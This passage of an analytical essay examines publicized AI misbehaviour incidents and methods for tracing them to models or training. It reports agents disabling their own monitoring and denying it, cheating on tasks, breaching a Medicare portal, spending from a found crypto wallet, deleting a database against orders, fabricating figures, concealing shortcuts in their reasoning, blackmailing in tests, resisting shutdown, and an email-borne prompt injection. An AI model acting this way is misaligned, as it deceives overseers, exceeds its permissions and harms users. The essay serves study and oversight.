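OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to the tasks they were given. The agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a problem that might be impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on their improvised message board came from the hardest 22%. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that both companies put much of the blame on hard tasks of this kind and on minor operational mistakes. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave a different explanation, quoted in Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. He thought that automatic graders had probably rewarded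 successful cheating in earlier training, which made the agents more likely to cheat again.

These explanations are compatible, since an impossible task may explain when an agent cheats and past rewards may explain why it is inclined to cheat at all. But the first is more comfortable for a developer, because choosing better tasks and closing a gap in a test environment are easier than changing what a model has learned. OpenAI has done some of both. It cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, and says it has improved its grading. If the attacks now stop, we won't learn which explanation was right, since an agent without internet access can't attack a website whatever its inclinations. Counting how often agents cheat inside the sealed tests, before and after the change in grading, would be much more informative.

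### Late and voluntary disclosure

What OpenAI chooses to disclose also affects what outsiders can conclude. In September 2026, researchers showed that OpenAI's agents had made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not announced the incident because it considered it similar to ones it had already shared. Soon afterwards, Fortune (2026) reported data showing that the agents' activity was more widespread than people had believed.

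OpenAI then published a framework for reporting such incidents, along with six examples. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The framework is voluntary, so a reader can't infer anything from an incident's absence. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (The Next Web) pointed out that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit neatly into either category.

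By mid-October the list had grown to 19 incidents. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. OpenAI added four incidents that week, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September. That points to poor monitoring more than concealment.

In an Australian incident, the delay in finding a breach can be separated from the delay in reporting it. On 19 June, an agent researching medical spending got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from emails that were tabled in parliament because a senator asked for them. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI notified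 the agency responsible by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to notify the agency after documenting it.

In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. The agency confirmed within five days that the vulnerability was real, so that part of the account no longer depends on the company's word.

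The government's response may change what companies are willing to say. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans penalties for developers that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, so companies would risk more by staying silent. An official review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. That might make companies more careful, but it would also give them a reason to describe an incident as unforeseeable.

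Sometimes a company admits that it can't explain what happened. In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine work had weakened the company's safety monitoring, apparently because they took ordinary instructions as permission. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The admission is believable, since a developer gains little by admitting that it doesn't understand its product. The suggestion of benign over-persistence deserves less weight, because "over-persistence" mostly restates what happened and the company had not yet run the evaluations that might show whether it was benign.

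### Asking the chatbot

Many people ask a chatbot why it wrote a strange reply, but the model usually has no record of its computation to consult. In a new chat, it may not have the original exchange either, and it may not be the same model that wrote the reply.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and got the data back. He could check that claim in a few minutes, but nobody could check the agent's other claim, that it had "panicked". People say such things after accidents, so a model trained on human writing might well produce that explanation whatever the cause.

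In controlled experiments, models have given wrong explanations for their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible step-by-step reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside one of its Claude models as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

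A model can also misreport its actions, which is easier to detect. In one of the monitoring cases, the agent removed the monitor and told the user it hadn't. Forlini describes other examples from OpenAI's first six disclosures. One model invented earnings figures for a California county. Another uploaded a file of its own so that it would have something to cite. A third, during training, left notes for its later self with advice such as "Be transparent only if asked". Given such cases, an agent's failure to mention a problem is poor evidence that there wasn't one.

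The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because its later steps can depend on that reasoning. In another of OpenAI's cases, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given and made a payment from it. Forlini reports that its log contains the question of whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned", so it is hard to argue that permission never came up. But the models in Turpin's experiment also wrote their reasoning before their answers, and that reasoning still left out what had influenced them. According to Fortune, OpenAI found in evaluations of its Astra model that such reasoning now reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

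An investigator can change the model's instructions and watch what it does, instead of asking it to explain itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that seemed to resist shutdown while working on maths problems. Its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. The resistance disappeared once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In a second case, Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one specified tool after that tool had stopped working properly, which looked like deliberate deception. It stopped breaking the rule when the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

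OpenAI could test its monitoring cases by rerunning the same tasks many times with an added sentence saying that the monitoring must stay in place. If the agents then left it alone, that would support the explanation that they had misread their instructions, though it wouldn't prove that they had meant no harm in the original runs. If they still weakened it, a misreading could no longer be the main explanation.

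## When has a publicized behaviour been traced to a model family or a training method?

Researchers have run proper experiments on only a few of the chatbot behaviours that made the news. They have given the same test to models from several developers, compared checkpoints from before and after a stage of training, and sometimes retrained a model on different data. Only some of the original conclusions held up in these experiments.

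An experiment on training normally shows that a method can cause a behaviour, which doesn't settle whether it did so in a publicized episode. Suppose engineers fine-tune a copy of the rail company's model on transcripts of rude staff, and its threats rise from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 4 in 10,000. If the chatbot that threatened the passenger had the same training, about three quarters of its threats would be due to it:

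share due to the training = (rate with it − rate without it) / rate with it

Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate how many lung cancers among smokers are due to smoking. It doesn't apply to people who never smoked. Likewise, if nobody trained the deployed chatbot on those transcripts, they caused none of its threats. Outsiders rarely know how a developer trained a particular model, so they can rarely tell whether something that can cause a behaviour did cause it in that model.

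### Gemini's self-loathing

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* covers reports from June to early August 2025 that Google's Gemini repeatedly berated itself while failing at a task. In a June screenshot described in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025), Gemini called itself a fool that nobody could trust any more, then deleted the code files it had created. The best-known case came from a Reddit user whose program Gemini couldn't fix. PC Gamer (2025) reported that Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and "all possible and impossible universes", then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

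On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, blamed Gemini's behaviour on an "annoying infinite looping bug". According to Windows Central (2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company had made some updates and was working on a permanent fix.

A loop explains the 86 repetitions well, because each repetition in a language model's context makes another one more probable. But a loop can repeat anything, including "let me check that file again", so it doesn't explain why Gemini was repeating an insult to itself. Something had made self-reproach a likely continuation before the loop began.

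Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested whether this was a lasting tendency and whether other models shared it. They compared nine models from the Gemini, Gemma (Google's downloadable models), Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo families. They gave each model a task, then told it two to seven times that its answer was wrong. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary requests from the WildChat dataset. They collected 4,000 responses per model and had Claude Sonnet 4 score them for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion. A second model rescored 260 responses, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the first.

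In the longest puzzle conversations, over 70% of the runs with Gemma 27B reached a score of 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Gemma and Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiralled into self-criticism, apologizing in one reply for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle", but unlike Gemma it stayed coherent. Gemma 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and with the WildChat requests no model reached 5 before the third turn. Asking a single question would therefore not have reproduced the behaviour in the Reddit exchange.

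These results support the third of the five claims, that the model does this under ordinary conditions, if a user repeatedly replying "that's wrong" counts as ordinary. It probably does for people who debug programs with a chatbot. The results also support the fourth claim, because the trait appeared only in Google's models. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of Google. That would be a reason for caution, but Google's own researchers have since built a version of the same test and found the trait in Gemini 3 Flash.

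These results weaken the bug explanation. Soligo and colleagues included GPT-5.2 in their comparison, a model released about four months after Kilpatrick's post, so whatever Google fixed in August had apparently not removed the tendency from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google may still have fixed the loop. The tests measured only the tone of replies, not how often Gemini deletes someone's files when its replies sound despondent.

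### Which stage of training produced the distress

To find out where the tendency came from, the same team compared base models with their post-trained versions. Base models don't hold conversations reliably, so they gave each model the opening of a reply and scored what it wrote next. The openings came from 20 distressed Gemma replies, which Claude had paraphrased so that the style wouldn't reveal which models were Gemma's. The team cut some replies off after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, and others at the first emotional phrase.

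The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved similarly. Post-training then made Gemma more likely to express distress and the other two less likely. Given a neutral opening, the post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%, while the post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. By the formula above, post-training accounts for about two thirds of Gemma's cases. This supports a version of the fifth claim, but only for post-training as a whole, because outsiders don't have Gemma's intermediate checkpoints and can't tell which step was responsible.

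The researchers also largely removed the behaviour by training Gemma with direct preference optimization on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. High-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on questions that had nothing to do with numbers. This is a useful repair but poor evidence about the cause, because training can remove a behaviour without reversing whatever produced it.

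All of this concerns Gemma, but the famous messages came from Gemini, whose base models only Google can test. In 2026 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind took the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The resulting models behaved remarkably like the production versions across a range of safety tests. Reinforcement learning, which comes later, therefore seems to have contributed little to these traits, and RLHF probably doesn't explain Gemini's character. The team doesn't extend the finding to other developers' models.

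In a further experiment, the Google DeepMind team fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training, with answers written by various other models. Negative emotion fell, and it made little difference which model had written the answers. The team's best guess is that something specific to Gemini's fine-tuning prompts encourages the behaviour. Pre-training also seems to matter, because OLMo's base model scored significantly lower for negative emotion after training on the same data. This makes it somewhat harder to apply the Gemma result directly to Gemini, since base Gemma had looked much like its rivals.

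Neither Gemini 3 model existed in August 2025. Fine-tuning probably also shaped the model that called itself a disgrace 86 times, but this is an inference from its successors and from Gemma.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from invented emails that a fictional engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that in most runs the model threatened to expose the affair.

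Much of the coverage blurred this. A year later, the German technology site heise still ran *Anthropic finds answer* under the headline "Why Claude blackmailed software developers". A reader who saw only that headline would reasonably take it for a report about customers, which is the second of the five claims. The test doesn't support that claim, because no deployed product had threatened a real person.

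Anthropic then ran a similar test on 16 models from several developers. In a passage quoted by Willison, it said that models from every developer had turned to blackmail or similar behaviour "in at least some cases". Anthropic's chart gives rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for both GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Fortune described 79% as the lowest rate, but the chart shows only five of the 16 models.

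So the blackmail was not specific to Claude. People who read about Opus 4 in May and concluded that Anthropic had built an unusually ruthless model had not compared it with any other model. Gemini's distress, however, did turn out to be specific to Gemini. The first reports of each behaviour covered only one company's model, so readers could not have learned from them which behaviour other models shared.

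The percentages are easy to misuse because they come from a situation that almost never arises. The scenario made blackmail the model's only way to avoid replacement or achieve its goal, and Anthropic called a more extreme version, in which a model could let an executive die, "extremely contrived". Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, so the result is evidence of a propensity, not just a capability. But a 96% rate in that scenario is compatible with a rate of practically zero in ordinary use, so the test doesn't establish the third claim either.

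In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations on models from six developers. Its write-up cites MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh as a "real-world warning sign" and says the agent published it to coerce him into reversing his decision. The simulations make it more believable that an agent could do this without being told to, but they can't show that this one did, since its operator may have ordered the attack.

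### Where the blackmail came from

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether the training meant to make Claude well behaved had accidentally rewarded such conduct, whether training for other skills had spilled over into it, or whether safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was mainly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user, with no examples of an agent using tools. When the model was given an inbox and threatened with shutdown, it drew on what it had learned in pre-training about how an AI in such a story behaves.

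One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers retrained Sonnet 4 on different sets of extra examples and measured its average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

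| Extra training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI resists and reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most informative because its examples contain no threatened AI and nothing to sabotage, so the model can't have learned to recognize the test. In a separate experiment, the team trained a base model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

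This comes closer than most research to showing what did cause the behaviour, because Anthropic knew exactly how it had trained Claude 4 and could experiment on a closely related model. Still, adding virtuous stories reduced blackmail, which doesn't prove that sinister stories had produced it. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) omits that hedge. A direct test would require removing such stories from the pre-training text and training the model again, which is extremely expensive.

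The other weak point is the case against spillover from training for other skills. The researchers rejected spillover partly because misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model. But that run used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it can't show what Claude 4's training in other skills, such as programming, had done. I think the gap in safety training is still the best explanation of the three, since filling it worked so well, but spillover may have contributed.

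Google's team used a different method to trace Gemini's blackmail. When the Gemini 3 Flash base model was trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it blackmailed in the test. When it was trained on OLMo's original answers to the same 10,000 prompts, it mostly didn't. The team then swapped the answers to 540 prompts that involved role-play. Putting Gemini's answers to those prompts into the OLMo set was enough to produce the blackmail, and putting OLMo's into the Gemini set was enough to remove it. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini blackmails because it's inclined to role-play.

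Deleting the 540 prompts, however, had almost no effect, apparently because other examples by the same model contained similar behaviour. An investigator who used only the most obvious test, removing the suspected cause, would have concluded that the role-play data was not responsible. Several other swaps also changed the blackmail rate, including one of just 89 prompts, so role-play was not the only influence. OLMo is also an imperfect comparison, because it rarely identifies the opportunity for blackmail.

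In both companies' explanations, the model treats the test as a story. But the explanations differ enough that one shouldn't assume a single cause just because models from every developer did the same thing.

### A penalty applied by accident

In October 2026, Google described a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

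The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Vocabulary associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

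Google also did a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. OpenAI never published such a comparison for the reward signal it blamed for GPT-4o's flattery. Google's comparison is good evidence for the fifth claim in its "can cause" form. But each side had only one small run, and two training runs can differ by chance, so the exact figures may not carry over to a larger model.

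No publicized episode has been linked to this run, and Google says it wasn't part of any production model. Cheng says in the same post that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that its Astra model's reasoning now reveals less about misbehaviour. A similar penalty could explain either finding, but only the companies' training records would show whether one was used.

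### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, is the best-known demonstration that training can have unexpected effects on a model's character. They fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic responses to general prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for coding. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did.

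The controls make this convincing. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, so the extra training alone wasn't responsible. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material didn't have the effect either. That code was still flawed, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly insert a vulnerability into a user's program.

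OpenAI reproduced the effect in June 2025 by training models on bad advice about other subjects. Its researchers found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that grew stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening the pattern made an aligned model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

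More recent experiments, such as Kaplan's and the one in *Conditional misalignment*, have shown how much such effects can depend on the reasoning setting and the system prompt.

GPT-4o without the fine-tuning never gave misaligned answers to Betley's selected questions, so the formula attributes practically all of the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers to the fine-tuning. In any real episode, it is uncertain whether the developer did similar fine-tuning.

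### Were Grok's posts emergent misalignment?

Some people have used this idea to explain Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. They argue that xAI had trained the model to be less "politically correct" and that this narrow training generalized to praising Hitler. That is possible given the laboratory results, but they don't show that it happened, and several facts about the episode suggest that it isn't the complete explanation.

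The timing is one reason to doubt that emergent misalignment caused the posts. Emergent misalignment is stored in a model's weights, so it should have been present before 7 July and lasted until xAI retrained or replaced the model. According to xAI, the posts began after an update restored some old instructions, and they stopped within 16 hours. A change to the weights would fit that timing only if xAI had deployed a new checkpoint and then withdrawn it, and the company says the cause was outside the model.

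The range of the misbehaviour is also evidence of its cause. Betley's models went wrong on many unrelated subjects. Grok's reported posts were mostly about Jews and Hitler, and many came in threads where a troll had already raised the subject. A model matching its users' tone would produce that pattern, whereas a broadly misaligned one should also have given malicious answers to questions about cooking or taxes. Anyone with an archive of Grok's replies from that week could look for such answers, and finding none would make emergent misalignment much less likely.

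Training might still have left Grok with a tendency that rarely showed until the three instructions brought it out, much as the effect of fine-tuning in *Conditional misalignment* depended on the prompt. The training and the instructions would then both be causes. Everything xAI has published is consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that Grok just followed instructions very closely.

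xAI could distinguish between them by running the original threads, with the three lines in place, on checkpoints from before and after the suspect training. If both checkpoints praised Hitler equally often, that training wasn't to blame. The company could also check whether anything like OpenAI's "toxic persona" pattern had grown stronger between the two. Outsiders can do neither, and they don't even know which training data they would be accusing.

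## What evidence would make a generalization sound?

xAI could settle much of the argument about Grok by running the same threads on two of its checkpoints. Other generalizations need other evidence, and some need much less. For the five claims that people base on a single screenshot, it would be roughly this:

1. **The exchange took place.** A server log, or a dated copy of a shared link that matches the user's exported data.
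2. **The product did this.** The full context, including the system prompt, memory and account settings, an identifier for the model version, and replays on that version that produce the behaviour again.
3. **The model does this under ordinary conditions.** Tests of the same model with a plain system prompt, on many conversations that nobody chose for their outcome.
4. **The model family shares the trait.** The same test on several siblings, earlier versions and rival models. If the rivals behave the same way, the trait isn't special to the family.
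5. **A training method causes it.** Models trained alike except for that one ingredient, with several training runs on each side.

The fifth claim needs several training runs because two models trained in the same way can still differ by chance. Sampling thousands of replies from each doesn't fix this, since there are still only two models. Suppose a company trains three models with RLHF and three without, and all three RLHF models threaten users more often than any of the others. There are 20 ways to pick three models out of six, so if RLHF made no difference, this result would have a 1 in 20 chance. With two models on each side the chance is 1 in 6, and with four it is 1 in 70.

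Comparing a model with earlier versions can show whether a behaviour is new. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The newer models evidently differed, but this comparison doesn't show whether they were more capable, more inclined to break out, or both.

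Any of the last four claims becomes more credible if someone uses it to correctly predict a new case. An investigator who blames the refund instruction in the invented rail company's system prompt could write down, before testing, that the chatbot will threaten people who ask three times for a refund but not people who ask three times for a timetable. An explanation made up to fit one transcript will often fail such a test, because many other features of the transcript could have caused the behaviour.

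### Replaying the rail company's threat

Suppose the rail company gives an investigator the server log of the conversation in which its chatbot threatened to publish a passenger's address. The log is genuine and contains no role-play. She restores the full context on the same checkpoint and generates the final reply 300 times. She repeats the test with the system prompt deleted, and again with the full context on a sibling model. She has decided in advance what counts as a threat, and the person who grades the replies doesn't know which test each one came from.

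| Test | Threats in 300 replies | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full context | 24 | 8% | 5.4% to 11.6% |
| Original model, no system prompt | 3 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Sibling model, full context | 21 | 7% | 4.6% to 10.5% |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest formula takes the observed rate p and goes 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side. For 3 threats in 300 replies that gives −0.1% to 2.1%, and a rate can't be negative. The table uses Wilson's interval, which works better for rare events. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

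(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The log had already established the first claim. The replays support the second, because the product, as supplied, threatens the passenger in about 8% of replies to this conversation. The rate across all conversations could be thousands of times lower.

The system prompt also affects the rate of threats. Deleting it lowered the rate by 7 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 10 points, so chance is a poor explanation. The rate was eight times as high with the prompt as without it, but the second test produced only three threats, so the true multiple could be anything from about 2.4 to 26. The prompt therefore accounts for between 59% and 96% of the threats in this conversation. To find out whether the refund instruction caused them, the investigator would have to delete only that line.

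The third claim is still unsupported. The model made three threats without the system prompt, which shows that it can, but all three came in a conversation that the investigator was studying because it had ended in a threat. The test is also flawed because the context still contains the chatbot's first two refusals, which it wrote with the system prompt in place. If those refusals were already hostile, they could lead to a threat even after the prompt is removed. The investigator should have the model generate those replies again without the prompt, and she still needs to test it in ordinary conversations.

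The sibling's rate of 7% is close to the original's 8%, which shows that the threat doesn't depend on some peculiarity of one checkpoint. (The two rates may not be equal, since the interval for the difference runs from 5 points higher for the original to 3 points higher for the sibling.) The result is only weak support for the fourth claim, because one sibling is a small sample of a family and both models had the same system prompt. A rival company's model might do the same if it were given that prompt.

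The 900 replies don't help test the fifth claim, because the investigator didn't vary the training. Blaming RLHF would still be as speculative as it was after the first reply.

### Edits that test an explanation

Researchers have begun to automate tests of this kind. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used a method called CHIVE on 4,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered each prompt ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a behaviour that wasn't obvious from the prompt and wrote a yes/no question to define it. An agent then edited the prompt to test possible causes, and Qwen answered each edited version ten times. A different model applied the same question to every answer, so the definition couldn't change to fit the explanation.

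Ten answers are enough to detect a common habit but not a rare threat. If 8% of a chatbot's answers contained a threat, there would be a 43% chance that none of the ten did.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) presents the results of such experiments in a format that would suit a postmortem. Its example is a model that explained a small computer program correctly, step by step, and then misstated the program's range of outputs about 87% of the time. The report gives that rate, then lists each supported cause with the edit that changed the rate, and the refuted causes with edits that made no difference. Companies rarely include refuted causes in their explanations, although doing so would let readers see which alternatives the company had considered.

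When an agent has taken hundreds of steps, the investigator must also find the step where it went wrong. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a suspected step by resetting the environment to its state just before that step, substituting a different action, and letting the agent continue without further intervention. It repeats this several times and records how often the agent completes the task. A high success rate shows that changing the step was enough for the agent to succeed. The step may not be the only cause, though, since a different change might also have worked.

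A sentence in a model's reasoning may influence its behaviour even if editing that sentence changes nothing. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers altered sentences in the written reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten replacements had little effect, often because they fitted the surrounding text badly and the model ignored or soon overrode them. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or the whistleblowing. Sentences about self-preservation had little influence even under this better test, although a journalist would naturally quote one as the motive for blackmail.

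### When the behaviour doesn't appear

Suppose the investigator gives the full context to a rival company's model and gets no threats in 300 replies. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of n clean replies is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of this result is found as follows:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

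p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Here the limit is 1%, well below the sibling's 7%, so the rival probably resists this prompt better. That would be the first real support for the fourth claim, though it would still rest on one sibling, one rival and one conversation.

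The rule also shows that a few clean replays prove little. Twenty clean replays exclude only rates above about 15%. To promise fewer than one threat in a million conversations, a company would need three million clean ones.

The limit applies only to the kind of run tested. Replaying one conversation 300 times doesn't show how the chatbot will treat the next passenger, and 300 different conversations about timetables are little evidence of how it handles refunds. The runs also have to include a chance to misbehave. IST reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had been involved in breaking into other organizations' systems. But those six had live internet access by mistake, and an agent without it couldn't have broken into anything. If only 1,000 of the runs had such access, the rate among runs where a break-in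 was possible would be 6 in 1,000.

### The comparison with drug safety

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their collection of posts from X with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. The regulator can't be sure that every report is reliable, but together the reports can still justify an investigation. The researchers likewise treat transcripts as grounds for a suspicion that should be checked against experiments and companies' records.

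Doctors can test such a suspicion by stopping the drug. If the rash fades and then returns when the patient takes the drug again, coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation. Deleting the rail company's system prompt and then restoring it is a similar test.

Reversing one change is especially useful when several things have changed at once, as when Microsoft both limited the length of Bing's conversations and revised its prompt. If Microsoft had allowed long conversations again and kept everything else the same, it could have learned how much the limit had reduced the threats.

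In some ways a chatbot is easier to test than a patient. Restarting a drug can be dangerous, and the patient's body may have changed since the first reaction. A replay starts from the same context every time, and a threat generated in a test frightens nobody. (An agent with a working email account is another matter.)

The comparison fails in other respects. A medicine keeps the same ingredients and has a batch number on the packet, while a chatbot can change overnight under the same name. Many users try to provoke a chatbot, but patients seldom try to bring on a side effect. A drug regulator can compare the number of reports with the number of prescriptions, whereas usually only the company knows how many conversations its chatbot has had. News of a chatbot's misbehaviour can also get into its search results and cause more of it, as happened to Grok, while a drug's side effects can't alter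 its ingredients.

### What a useful incident report would contain

Most of the evidence for the second claim, and the means of testing the third, are in the company's hands. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose what developers should report after an incident and what they should keep in case an investigator asks. They divide the possible causes into three groups:

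- system factors, such as training data, the system prompt and the software around the model
- contextual factors, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a malicious web page
- "cognitive errors", such as overlooking an input or misjudging what it means

The third group describes flaws in what the agent does, whether or not anything like human thought lies behind them. One incident can involve factors from more than one group. If an agent sends private data to a stranger because of a hidden instruction on a web page, the page is a contextual factor and the lack of a filter is a system factor.

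A report of the case would name the exact model and system version, describe the agent's tools, and include a redacted log. It would also give settings such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. With the same seed, version and settings, an investigator may be able to regenerate the same reply, which would be good evidence that the exchange happened. She would need many different seeds to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. The developer would keep the full logs and a record of what changed in each new version, and in serious cases would give investigators access to the model.

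Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what evidence is currently missing. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices don't show whether the model failed to recognize the instructions as malicious or recognized them and complied anyway. These are different faults that might need different fixes. METR had a similar difficulty with its catalogue of agent incidents, because many had too little public information to interpret easily.

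The proposal would help much less with the last two claims. A complete log of one company's incident contains no results from a rival's model, and a description of the training doesn't show what the model would have done without that training.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text published by CounselStack lists four things that the reporting form must cover: the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require a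 log, a system prompt or replays.

Few chatbot episodes would meet the definition, which Goodwin (2025) summarizes as covering events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A threat to publish a passenger's address fits neither example. Mission Local reports that a state official told a legislative hearing in August that even the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

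Members of the public can submit reports too, but the office is only required to review those from developers. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the incidents. The summary might show that a certain kind of incident is becoming more common, but readers couldn't use it to check a claim about a named model.

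California's law may change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or evaluation. That could create records that don't exist now, though outsiders might not get to see them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so weaknesses in California's form could spread.

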